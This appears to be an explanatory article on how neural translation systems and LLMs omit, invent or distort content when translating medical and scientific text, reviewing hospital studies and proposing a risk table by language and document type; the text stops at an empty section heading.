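# Faithfulness errors in AI translation of medical and scientific text

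## What a faithful translation is and how language models translate

Machine translation is translation by software. People have long used it to get the gist of a web page or a menu, where a mistake does little harm. Hospitals, patients and researchers now also use it for discharge instructions (written directions for patients going home from hospital), medicine labels and scientific papers, where a mistake can do serious harm. There are two main kinds of software. A neural translation system, like the one Google Translate adopted in 2016, is a neural network trained only to translate. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general text model that translates when someone asks it to. Both now produce fluent sentences in dozens of languages, but fluency is poor evidence that a translation matches the original.

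### Fluency and faithfulness

A faithful translation conveys everything in the original, called the source text, without adding to it or contradicting it. Fluency, which is separate from faithfulness, is how well the translation reads in its own language, regardless of the source. The distinction goes back at least to 1993, when White and colleagues separated fluency from "adequacy", the extent to which a translation preserves the source's content (recounted in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

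A translation can be grammatical and still unfaithful. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used Google Translate to put 20 common instructions into seven languages, then asked native speakers to explain the results back in English. One instruction was for a patient with too much Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin, in the blood: "Do not take any more Coumadin until your doctor reviews the results." In Chinese, it became an instruction to take no more soybean until the doctor reviewed the results. Only one noun is wrong, but a patient who followed the translation exactly would keep taking the drug and risk a serious bleed.

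That software dates from 2019, but newer systems make the same kind of mistake. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) tested LLMs on translating and simplifying text between English and French. In one output, a sentence about outpatients with pneumonia became an equally well-formed sentence about outpatients with a urinary tract infection, while the drugs and the comparison between them stayed the same. Such drastic changes in meaning were rare (six outputs), but no reader could have spotted this one without the source.

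Xiao and colleagues tested which translation errors readers notice. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors read short Spanish messages beside English translations, rated each translation, and picked which of two photographs matched the message. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, a Spanish sentence about stepping on letters and signs became "Write letters and signs of many languages." Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning, and those with none missed even the errors that other English speakers had caught from the English alone. When a mistranslation pointed to the wrong photograph, people with little or no Spanish tended to choose it. The stakes were low, the researchers made up the errors, and only 36 visitors had good Spanish, so the study is weak evidence of how a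 worried patient reads a medicine sheet. Still, like the visitors with no Spanish, the patient can read only the translation, while the clinician who hands over the sheet can usually read only the source.

### How a model produces a translation

Both kinds of software build a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In a neural translation system, a component called the encoder converts the whole source sentence into lists of numbers. A second component, the decoder, then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the source and on the tokens already produced. The program picks one, adds it to the output and repeats. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source $x$ is the product of these steps:

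$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

One entry in the vocabulary is an end marker. When the program picks it, the translation is over.

Most LLMs have only a decoder (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The request, the source text and the translation so far form one sequence, and the model computes the next token from everything before it. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a neural machine translation system learns the probability of a target sentence given a source sentence, while an LLM learns the probability of each token given the preceding tokens, which include the source text when it translates.

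Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* that LLMs handle long passages and specialised vocabulary better than neural machine translation systems, and can simplify or summarise as well as translate. But Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) report in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* that when Seattle Children's Hospital compared the two kinds of system, its informatics leaders strongly preferred the neural one because they feared that an LLM would invent content. The hospital's language staff also preferred the neural system's output in a small trial.

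Suppose a model is translating "Take one tablet a day with food" into Spanish and has produced "Tome una tableta al día". It then assigns probabilities to "con" (with), a full stop, and every other possible continuation. If it chooses "con", the rest of the instruction follows. If it chooses the full stop, the translation omits "with food" but is still a grammatical Spanish sentence. The model nearly always chooses "con", because the source makes it likely and developers train on mostly complete translations. However, no step in the calculation checks that every part of the source has a counterpart in the output.

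Statistical systems, the generation before neural ones, did have such a step. They kept a list with one entry per source word, changed each entry from 0 to 1 once the word was translated, and finished when every entry was 1 (*Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 survey). Neural systems dropped the list. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) attributed two faults to its absence, skipping words and translating words more than once, and added a form of tracking back in. According to the 2019 survey, though, such fixes do not transfer easily to the Transformer, the network design that today's LLMs use.

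The way a program chooses among candidate translations can also work against completeness. Many translation programs keep several candidates and select the one with the highest score

$$\frac{\log P(Y \mid X)}{|Y|^{\alpha}}$$

where $|Y|$ is the length of the candidate and $\alpha$ is a setting, often 1. With $\alpha = 1$ this is an average per token, and hard passages drag an average down. Suppose the opening sentences of a leaflet take 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, and a difficult last sentence takes 10 tokens at −0.9. The full translation scores −13/30, or about −0.43. A candidate that stops before the last sentence starts from −0.2, and it still wins unless the model gives the premature end marker a probability below about 1%. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*,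 who worked this out in general form, found that the end marker does become less probable when the output is incomplete, but often not by enough. Chat assistants typically sample one token after another instead of comparing whole candidates, so the arithmetic does not carry over to them exactly. They lack a completeness check all the same.

### The kinds of error

An omission is source content that is missing from the translation. One example that Martos and colleagues give for their scoring scale is an action plan for a child's illness. The source describes the child as feeling unwell and needing rescue and controller medicines to keep from getting worse. The translation keeps the description of the child feeling unwell but leaves out the medicines.

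Hallucination is content in the translation that has no basis in the source. If a source gives no duration and the translation has the patient taking the tablets "for seven days", the seven days are a hallucination. Sometimes the entire translation is invented. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports whole sets of medical conversations in Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, for which the English output had nothing to do with the source. Other outputs stayed on topic but matched no source sentence, or translated the sentence and then added to it.

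The definition is strict enough to count some helpful additions as unfaithful. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had hospital translators comment on the output of three tools. ChatGPT-4 had explained a medical acronym that the English text did not. The translators were concerned about the tools that left such acronyms unexplained, because Brazilian and Albanian patients would not recognise them. A reviewer still has to find and approve additions, even useful ones.

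Errors in doses and numbers include wrong units. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined machine-translated test questions and found a school mathematics problem whose Slovenian version had changed feet to metres, which ruined the calculation. The same kind of error on a medicine label, such as milligrams becoming millilitres, could give a patient the wrong dose.

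A negation error is a "not", "never" or "without" that the translation loses, adds or attaches to the wrong words. Without its "not", the Coumadin instruction becomes an order to take more. Current LLMs rarely make this error on the test sentences in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026). Negative Chinese sentences produced more apparent failures, but when the researchers read the English, about nine in ten of these were correct translations that used an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear". These results don't show how well LLMs would handle a discharge letter with exceptions nested inside prohibitions.

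A wrong term is a word or name that means something different from the one in the source. The Seattle examples include a nasogastric tube (a feeding tube through the nose) that became a test tube, and changes in "sensation" after surgery that became changes in "poetry". Taira and colleagues found an Armenian translation in which ibuprofen became an anti-tank missile. Absurd errors like this probably do less harm than plausible ones, since the reader knows that something has gone wrong.

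Errors of the same type can differ in how much they matter. An error is clinically significant if qualified reviewers judge that it could delay or impair a patient's care or harm the patient. Martos and colleagues scored severity on a scale from 1 to 5, including 1 (harms the patient), 2 (impairs care), 3 (delays care) and 5 (no effect), and counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. The missing rescue medicines scored 1. Another omission, the words "on-call" after "Orthopedic Resident" in a line that still gave the right telephone number, scored 5.

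Reviewers usually score a translation by segment, which is a sentence or short passage. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), translators mark each error by type and severity and add up the marks into a score. The version that Thellmann and colleagues used separates accuracy errors from errors of fluency and style, and major errors from minor ones. In post-editing, a qualified translator corrects a machine translation. A reference translation is a human translation used as the standard of comparison for another translation. Where no reference exists, quality estimation computes a score from the source and the output alone. In back-translation, the output is translated into the source language again so that someone who cannot read the target language can compare the result with the original.

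### Why some languages fare worse

A low-resource language has little text available for training models. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use for training. Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese each have more than 1%, Korean and Arabic between 0.1% and 1%, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole less than 0.1%. A model learns its probabilities from its training text, so it has few examples to learn from in a low-resource language, and the fewest for the medical words that matter most.

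Hospitals that try to fill the gap face the same scarcity. Seattle Children's gave its translation system 1,917 professionally translated documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. It could not add any in Somali because the vendor had not enabled that option. The system's Somali translations were by far its worst.

Scarcity also varies within a single language. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three commercial LLMs on Galen, a Roman-era physician who wrote in Greek. The models translated his explanatory prose adequately but made critical errors where the text was dense with technical terms that are rare in surviving Greek literature. A model's general reputation for handling a language well is therefore weak evidence that it will translate a specialist text in that language accurately.

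The amount of training text only partly explains translation quality. Vietnamese and Chinese count as high-resource languages, yet in Seattle the AI translations for both were well below professional quality. Martos and colleagues point to differences between English and Chinese sentence structure as one known cause.

Studies disagree on whether the gap persists in newer models. Anyaegbuna and colleagues translated 22 patient leaflets with four LLMs from late 2025 and found no significant difference in preserved meaning between the low-resource and high-resource groups. They relied on automatic similarity scores, which they acknowledge may miss an invented dose or a "take" that should be "do not take". *HealMed* (2026) suggests that the gap persists, though its evidence is less direct. It compared LLMs' results on machine-translated medical test questions with their results on expert-reviewed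 versions, and the results differed most in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. For now, it is safer to assume that translations into low-resource languages need more checking.

### How much people use it, and what they get without it

A widely repeated figure is that 57% of US physicians use AI translation or plan to within a year. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite it and describe translation as the use of AI that doctors are adopting fastest. The figure comes from the American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025), a survey of 1,183 physicians in November 2024. The 57% combines the 34% who already used translation tools or meant to start immediately with the 23% who expected to start within the next year. In a separate question about current use in their practice, 14% of physicians reported using AI for translation, compared with 21% for visit documentation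 and 20% for discharge instructions and care plans.

Far more physicians plan to use AI for translation than currently do. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 18% of physicians said they used AI for translation. Another figure, 57%, is the share who already used it or expected to by the end of 2026, but the AMA put that question only to physicians who considered translation relevant to their practice. Four other uses of AI ranked higher. The 18% figure is the better measure of current use, though "translation services" may cover conversations as well as documents. It also leaves out patients who translate their own papers. Nobody counts those patients, but the Google Translate app alone had passed a billion installations by 2021, and Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are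 not professional translators.

The other common figure, on need, is that only 8% of patients who prefer a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. Wu and colleagues take it from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 100 such discharges, from 2017 to 2022, at one safety-net hospital in New England (a hospital that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay). The sample had 20 discharges from each of five language groups. Four of the 20 Spanish speakers received instructions in their own language, compared with two of the Haitian Creole speakers, one each of the Cape Verdean Creole and Vietnamese speakers, and none of the 20 who spoke other languages. If each group's rate were the same, a hospital with mostly Spanish-speaking patients would have a higher overall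 rate.

Other hospitals do better. In *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, 55% of patients with a non-English preference had instructions in their language, compared with 99% of English speakers. The 8% figure comes from one hospital and should not be treated as a national rate. Both studies still show a large gap, and it affects many people, since 27.3 million US residents prefer a language other than English.

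Speed is a large part of the reason. Martos and colleagues report that professional translation of a document can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more commonly takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Lopez and colleagues also cite cost and translation teams too small to meet demand. Without machine translation, many of these patients would realistically get their instructions in English.

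## Judging whether a text and language are suitable for machine translation

Whether a machine translation is good enough to give to a patient depends first on the language. When reviewers graded translations of hospital instructions, recent systems' Spanish translations were nearly as good as those by professional translators. In Somali, one system made a clinically significant error in nine out of ten passages. The wording and content of the source text also matter, though researchers have measured their effect less thoroughly.

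### The Seattle comparison

The Seattle Children's Hospital study is the most informative because Martos and colleagues graded machine and professional translations of the same discharge sheets, which families had received in English. They used 34 sheets issued between May 2023 and May 2024, skipping repeat diagnoses so that one common condition would not dominate. Clinicians had built 27 of them from templates and typed most of the rest from scratch. A vendor's professional translators and Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's neural translation system, each translated every sheet into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

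Before the main comparison, the hospital checked whether customising the translation system with its own translated documents had improved it. Bilingual staff compared two sheets per language from the standard and customised versions, without knowing which was which. Only the Vietnamese translations had improved. The Spanish ones had not, although the hospital had supplied more than four times as many Spanish documents as Vietnamese ones, and the customised output tended to use more complex language, which is a drawback in a sheet for families. The researchers then used the customised version for Vietnamese and the standard one for the other three languages. The test was small, but a hospital should still check that its own documents help before relying on them.

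The sheets were divided into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two professional translators who had not worked on the translations practised grading together on six sheets, then each graded about half the sections. They did not know which versions came from software, and the same person always graded both versions of a sheet. If a grader could not tell whether an error was clinically significant, two paediatricians decided. The table gives the number of sections, and of whole sheets, with at least one clinically significant error.

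| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Sheets: machine | Sheets: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
| Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

The professional columns give the human baseline, which is well above zero. More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets contained an error that a grader thought could delay care or cause greater harm. Strict grading may explain some of this. But the same people graded the machine translations, so strictness alone cannot explain why the machine's error rate was about three times the professional rate in Vietnamese and Chinese, and seven times in Somali.

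The graders gave the worst score to the translation that turned a feeding tube into a test tube. They scored a milder error in a list of reasons to call the heart specialist after a catheter procedure. "Limping" was translated as something unintelligible, and the graders scored this as a delay to care because a parent would not know to call about a limp. When "lethargy" became "excessive sleeping", they judged the effect unclear and did not count it, so the figures in the table leave out changes in meaning of that size.

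In Spanish, the machine also nearly matched the professionals on average severity of errors (4.66 against 4.69 out of 5), but it was clearly less fluent (3.82 against 4.20). The researchers could not quite conclude that it preserved meaning as well as the professionals did, because they had decided in advance to tolerate a gap of less than 0.2 points and the margin of error on the gap reached exactly 0.2. The machine produced eight flawed Spanish sheets and the professionals four. Chance could easily produce that difference, but 34 sheets are too few to rule out that the machine's rate really is double.

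The study has other limits. Different people graded each language, so the results cannot show that the Chinese output was worse than the Vietnamese, only that both were worse than the professional versions. Graders may have recognised the machine translations from their clumsy phrasing. All the data came from one product at one children's hospital.

### From sections to whole sheets

A patient takes home a whole sheet, so the sheet columns matter more than the section columns. If a fraction $p$ of sections is flawed and errors fall independently, the chance that a sheet of $n$ sections has at least one flawed section is

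$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

The 34 Seattle sheets contain 148 sections, an average of 4.35 per sheet. For Spanish, $p$ is 10/148, so the formula predicts that 26% of machine-translated sheets will be flawed. Graders found 23.5%. The formula predicts 96% for Chinese, where graders found 88.2%, and 90% for Vietnamese, where they found 82.4%.

In all three languages, fewer sheets were flawed than the formula predicts. Differences in sheet length could explain this. The formula treats every sheet as average in length, but the real ones ran from 76 to 1,177 words. Unequal lengths lower the expected number of flawed sheets, because a tenth section adds little risk to a sheet that is probably flawed already. If half of the sheets had two sections and the other half six or seven, for the same total of 148, independent errors would spoil 88% of the Chinese sheets and 25% of the Spanish ones, almost exactly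 what the graders found. Clustering, where several errors fall in one sheet and none in the next, would also lower the number of flawed sheets, but the machine's errors show little sign of it beyond what length explains.

The errors in the professional Spanish translations do look clustered. All ten flawed sections fell in four sheets, whereas independent errors would have spread over eight or nine. Perhaps one translator worked less carefully than usual, or a few sources were unusually hard, but the study does not give a reason. Someone who finds an error in a professional's sheet therefore has reason to check the rest of that sheet more closely, but a clean first page of machine translation gives little reassurance that the second is also clean.

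The risk of error also grows with the length of the text. A Spanish sheet of one or two sections has roughly a 7% to 13% chance of containing a clinically significant error. The longest sheet in the sample would have had at least 15 sections, and at the same rate per section its chance is about 65%. Cutting text that the patient does not need is therefore a simple way to reduce the risk.

### Results from 2019 to 2025

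*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of the neural version of Google Translate on discharge instructions. The study used 100 instructions that emergency clinicians had written as free text, 647 sentences in all, and deliberately included many with medication changes. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English, and clinicians judged whether each sentence kept its content and whether any error could cause harm. Google Translate translated 92% of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Potentially harmful errors appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese.

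Those harm rates are per sentence, and the instructions averaged six and a half sentences. If harmful errors occurred independently, about 14% of the Spanish sheets and 41% of the Chinese ones would have contained at least one.

Taira and colleagues extended the comparison to seven languages, using volunteers with no medical or translation training. The volunteers judged that the meaning survived in 94% of Spanish translations, 90% of Tagalog, 82.5% of Korean, 82% of Chinese, 77.5% of Vietnamese, 67.5% of Farsi and 55% of Armenian. Only two people rated the Farsi translations and two the Armenian, and the true Armenian rate could be anywhere from 38% to 71%. The Spanish and Chinese figures are still almost the same as those of Khoong and colleagues, who relied on professionals.

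Neither study included a comparison with human translators. Ryan Brewster, Priscilla Gonzalez and colleagues made one in 2024, translating 20 standard instructions for childhood conditions with ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and a professional service, according to Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024). In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, all three had similarly low rates of clinically significant error. In Haitian Creole, the rates were 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals. ChatGPT did worse there than Google Translate, an older kind of system, which is a reason to doubt that switching to an LLM automatically solves the problem of low-resource languages.

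GPT was a better choice than Google Translate for better-resourced languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions and found that both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong, 2024), an early analysis of 50 real instructions, put the Chinese figures at 94.6% for GPT and 89.5% for Google Translate. *Beyond translation*, a review by Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), reports that accuracy in Russian fell to about 89% and 80% respectively. At most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

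That 6% is hard to reconcile with the Seattle study, where 88% of the machine-translated Chinese sheets had a clinically significant error. The studies used different systems and different sheets, but a more likely explanation is that their reviewers had different thresholds for harm, since the Seattle graders also found fault with 59% of the professionally translated Chinese sheets. Error rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly. It is safer to compare machine and professional translations graded by the same people, so studies with a human baseline deserve more weight.

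Two studies from 2026 tested LLMs that were then one or two years old. Wu and colleagues ran four short instruction sheets, of 65 to 109 words, through the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One hospital translator per language graded the results. For Copilot and Google Translate each, the translators found potential harm in two of the four Albanian translations and one of the four Portuguese ones. They found none in the ChatGPT-4 translations or in any of the Vietnamese ones.

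ChatGPT-4's twelve clean sheets are weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that produced harmful sheets 22% of the time would still produce twelve clean ones in a row about one time in twenty. The Vietnamese result is also hard to reconcile with Seattle's 41% of sections, and four short sheets judged by one grader are not enough to overturn the Seattle finding.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample of 100 free-text instructions, drawn at random from a Boston emergency department. The team refined the prompt on earlier batches, then translated the instructions into Spanish with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations on a five-point scale, and average scores ranged from 4.8 to 5.0. The team reviewed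 any translation that received a score of 3 or below. Only one scored that low, because a reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", which the team then accepted as one of several correct terms.

Finding no errors in 100 sheets makes a true error rate above about 3% unlikely, at least by these reviewers' standards. The study had no professional translations for comparison, so it is unclear how strict those standards were. The result fits the authors' report that GPT-4o matched human translation into Spanish in an earlier test on 20 children's sheets.

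### How far the older results still apply

Nobody has repeated the Seattle design with a model released in 2026. The closest studies use different kinds of text. On 28 February 2026, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini five breast imaging reports to translate into plain Arabic (*Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*). They told the models to keep every measurement, every left and right, and every BI-RADS category (a standard code for how suspicious a finding is) exactly as written. Fifty radiologists then rated the translations without knowing which model had produced them.

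Three current models given the same instructions differed noticeably, with average scores out of 5 of 3.73 for Gemini, 3.54 for DeepSeek and 3.03 for ChatGPT. The researchers themselves checked the 15 translations for left-right errors and found none. The scores' implications for safety are less clear. Ratings for clarity, completeness and safe wording had correlations above 0.90, which suggests that each radiologist mostly gave one general impression. The study did not count clinically significant errors, and its prompt asked for simplification as well as translation.

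*Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepL, a widely used commercial translation service, on German and English, a pair with plentiful training text. In January 2026, DeepL translated 310 radiology reports from Heidelberg into English. Eight radiologists gave 520 ratings, of which 65% were good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. One translation turned *Mehrsklerosierung*, which means increased sclerosis (a hardening of tissue), into "multiple sclerosis", an unrelated disease. Another turned a joint between the bones of a toe or finger into the joint at the base of a toe.

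When all eight radiologists rated the same 30 reports, their scores agreed hardly more than by chance, although they mostly corrected the same passages. This supports the suspicion that scores depend heavily on the rater. Seibold and colleagues also ran 51 configurations of other systems, and commercial LLMs, led by GPT-5.1, came closest to the radiologists' corrected texts. The familiar errors in abbreviations, technical terms, anatomy and diagnoses still recurred. Errors such as confusing left and right, or getting a negation or recommendation wrong, were rarer.

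For low-resource languages, the newest evidence is thin and discouraging. Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center, gave hospital translators phrases that Google Translate and ChatGPT had put into Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, without showing them the English. Both tools had produced nonsense and made-up words. Jue gives no error counts, so the test shows only that the failure still happens. Anyaegbuna and colleagues report more encouraging scores, but these are automatic and cannot settle whether the tools are reliable in low-resource languages. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025) includes Somali, with ChatGPT-4o and human reviewers, but mainly tests what post-editing adds. Speech is harder still. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) found error rates of 33.3% for the app's voice mode and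 4.8% for interpreters across six languages.

The older studies are a better guide to how languages rank than to absolute error rates. Spanish has ranked first or nearly first in every comparison since 2019, across different systems and graders, and languages with little training text have repeatedly ranked last. The Google Translate figures for Spanish are probably too pessimistic now. The Seattle figures for Chinese and Vietnamese may be too, because they come from a dedicated neural system and LLMs have since done better on Chinese, but nobody has shown how far off the figures are. There is no good evidence that the problem has gone away for Somali, Haitian Creole and similar languages.

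### What makes a source text risky

Some of the errors Khoong and colleagues found came from the English source text. A clinician had typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and both translations rendered this as a patch or spot on the back. "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. An English-speaking reader would have understood both without noticing a problem. Sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had 2.6 times the odds of being mistranslated in either language, and a quarter of such sentences in Chinese had potential for harm.

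Correct English can also be risky to translate if it is ambiguous. One instruction told the patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could speak with their kidney doctor. In hospitals, "hold" means to stop giving a medicine temporarily. The Spanish version told the patient to keep the medicine until then, and the Chinese version told them to keep taking it. Clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. "Stop taking the kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor" would have avoided the ambiguity.

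The risk of harmful errors also depends on a sentence's topic. In Chinese, 16% of sentences about medicines and 12% of those about follow-up had potentially harmful errors, compared with 5% of those explaining a diagnosis and none of the greetings. The order was similar in Spanish, but the rates were lower. In Spanish, harmful errors were more likely in instructions written above an eighth-grade reading level (roughly age 13 or 14). In Chinese, medical terms and colloquial phrases raised the odds of harmful errors, though the estimate for colloquial phrases is based on only ten sentences, so the size of that increase is very uncertain.

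Difficult English may also explain some of the apparent differences between languages. Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the lower Russian accuracy in Kong's study to clinicians' unusual word use and long sentences with many clauses, rather than to a shortage of Russian text. If they are right, the hospital could improve its Russian translations by writing simpler English. Difficult English does not easily explain the Seattle results, which ranged from 7% to 92% across four languages translated from the same English sheets.

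The translators in Wu's study pointed out other details that a writer can fix. None of the three tools translated "PCP" (primary care physician) in a way that Brazilian or Albanian patients would easily understand. In a sheet about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate translated "dates" as appointments in Albanian. The translators also wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could match them at the pharmacy.

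For hurried or untidy notes, Lopez and colleagues suggest using one prompt to have an LLM tidy the English and a second to have it translate the result. This could remove typos and jargon with little effort. But tidying can also drop or change content, so someone who reads English should compare the tidied version with the original before it is translated. The clinician who wrote the note can do this even without knowing the target language.

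Rare vocabulary is another warning sign. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* found that LLMs failed on rare terms in Galen's Greek. It proposes counting how often each term appears in a large body of text and sending passages with many rare terms to an expert first. This might also work for clinical letters about unusual diseases, though nobody has tried it there.

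### Sorting texts before translating them

The first and simplest check is whether a professional translation already exists. Many hospital record systems hold ready-made sheets on common conditions in several languages, and Taira and colleagues recommend using those for general information. Four-fifths of the Seattle sheets came from templates, which should also be translated professionally, because one translation can serve every later patient and leave only the personal additions to handle.

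For the remaining texts, Kokorelias and colleagues propose three levels of risk. Scheduling messages and general notices are low-risk, and staff may use AI translation after basic checks. Routine discharge instructions are moderate-risk, and a clinician or other staff member should verify the translation and ask patients to explain the instructions in their own words. Consent discussions, complex diagnoses, and mental health and end-of-life conversations are high-risk and need professionals. The scheme is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for language, so a Spanish and a Somali discharge sheet would get the same rating. Routine instructions can also be riskier than the label suggests, as the sheet about the kidney medicine was.

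Lopez and colleagues judge suitability by the combination of language and document type. They would start with combinations that a hospital has shown to work, such as routine discharge summaries in Spanish, and leave others, such as Korean consent forms for surgery, to human translators. They add that correcting a bad draft can take longer than translating from scratch. A machine draft therefore saves no time in a language where nine out of ten sections need repair.

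The table below combines their approach with the error rates above. Nobody has tested the table as a whole, and a hospital should adjust the rows to its own results. In the United States, federal rules require human review for many of the texts in the last two columns.

| Language | Little harm if wrong: opening hours, directions, general notices | Some harm: routine advice on diet, rest, wound care | Serious harm: doses, stopping or starting a medicine, when to come back, consent |
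|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese | Machine translation, with a quick look by bilingual staff | Machine draft that a qualified translator checks | Machine draft that a qualified translator corrects line by line; consent forms go to a human translator |
| Chinese, Vietnamese, Russian, Korean, Tagalog | Machine translation that bilingual staff check | Machine draft that a qualified translator corrects | Human translation |
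| Somali, Haitian Creole, Armenian, Farsi, Amharic, Tigrinya, and any language without a local test | Machine draft that a qualified translator corrects, or human translation | Human translation | Human translation |

A sheet's most dangerous line determines which column it belongs in. A page of advice on rest and fluids moves to the last column if one sentence changes the dose of a blood thinner. When translators are short of time, a hospital could send them that sentence first and use software to draft the rest for checking.

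"Language" in the first column has to mean the written form that the patient reads. Taira and colleagues' first Farsi worksheet ran from left to right, which made it illegible, and their volunteers raised differences between Persian, Afghan and Tajik varieties and between traditional and modern Chinese characters. The Boston dispute over "concussion" was a mild case of the same problem within Spanish.

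A hospital needs a local test before it moves a language up a row. If qualified reviewers find no clinically significant error in the test sheets, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of sheets, which is about 10% for 30 sheets and about 1% for 300. Including some professional translations without telling the reviewers helps, because the rate at which they report errors in those shows how strict they are. The test should use real sheets, typos included, and the hospital should repeat it when the vendor changes the model.

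A clinic notice about holiday opening hours for Spanish-speaking patients falls in the top left cell, and a bilingual receptionist can check the dates in a minute. A sheet telling a Vietnamese-speaking patient to hold a kidney medicine needs to be rewritten in plain English and then translated by a human. A sheet for a Somali-speaking family leaving the emergency department within the hour also needs a human translator, who will probably not finish in time. Taira and colleagues recommend giving such a family the English sheet, having a qualified interpreter go through it aloud in person or by phone, and asking the family to repeat the instructions before the interpreter leaves.

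## Finding omissions and invented content

The first check on a finished translation is whether it contains everything in the source and nothing else. This requires comparing it with the source, because an omission leaves no visible gap in the translation. Omissions and invented content are now rare per sentence in well-resourced languages, but a single error, like the missing asthma medicines in the Seattle study, can be enough to cause harm. In a few low-resource languages, invented content can still replace a whole conversation.

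### Why models drop or add content

Some omissions and invented content originate in the training data. The M2M-100 translation systems, which *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) tested, were trained on 7.5 billion sentences crawled from the web. Developers cannot check that many by hand, and some of the sentence pairs will not match. The supposed translation may be a summary, include a caption missing from the original, or belong to a different sentence. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to omit or add content when it translates.

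A model can also sometimes choose its next word based mainly on the words it has already produced, with little influence from the source. After "take the tablets with plenty of", the word "water" is likely almost regardless of the original. Some detection methods make use of this. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes one, ALTI+, that looks for sentences to which the source contributed very little. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a hospital using a commercial service does not have.

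Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, had four commercial LLMs translate about four million English texts into 11 widely used languages. Failures such as invented details or output in the wrong language were most common in texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. The rate was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. The researchers suggest that very short texts give too little context and that models lose track of very long ones, but they did not test either explanation. For someone preparing a discharge sheet, this is a reason to translate it in short paragraphs of roughly 20 to 80 words, rather than as single bullet points or one whole document.

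Some features of the source text also seem to trigger invented content. Slator's *How Apple Wants to Fix Hallucinations in AI Translation*, a 2025 article on research from Apple and Boston University, lists quotations, web addresses and words in capitals. Discharge sheets often contain a link to the clinic's website and a warning in capitals.

These errors are worse in languages that were rare in the model's training data, because the model gets little information from the source sentence and falls back on patterns that were more common in training. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* found that invented content was concentrated in low-resource languages and in translation out of English, and exceeded 10% of the output in some directions. Those models date from 2023, but the pattern has lasted.

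### The forms that invented content takes

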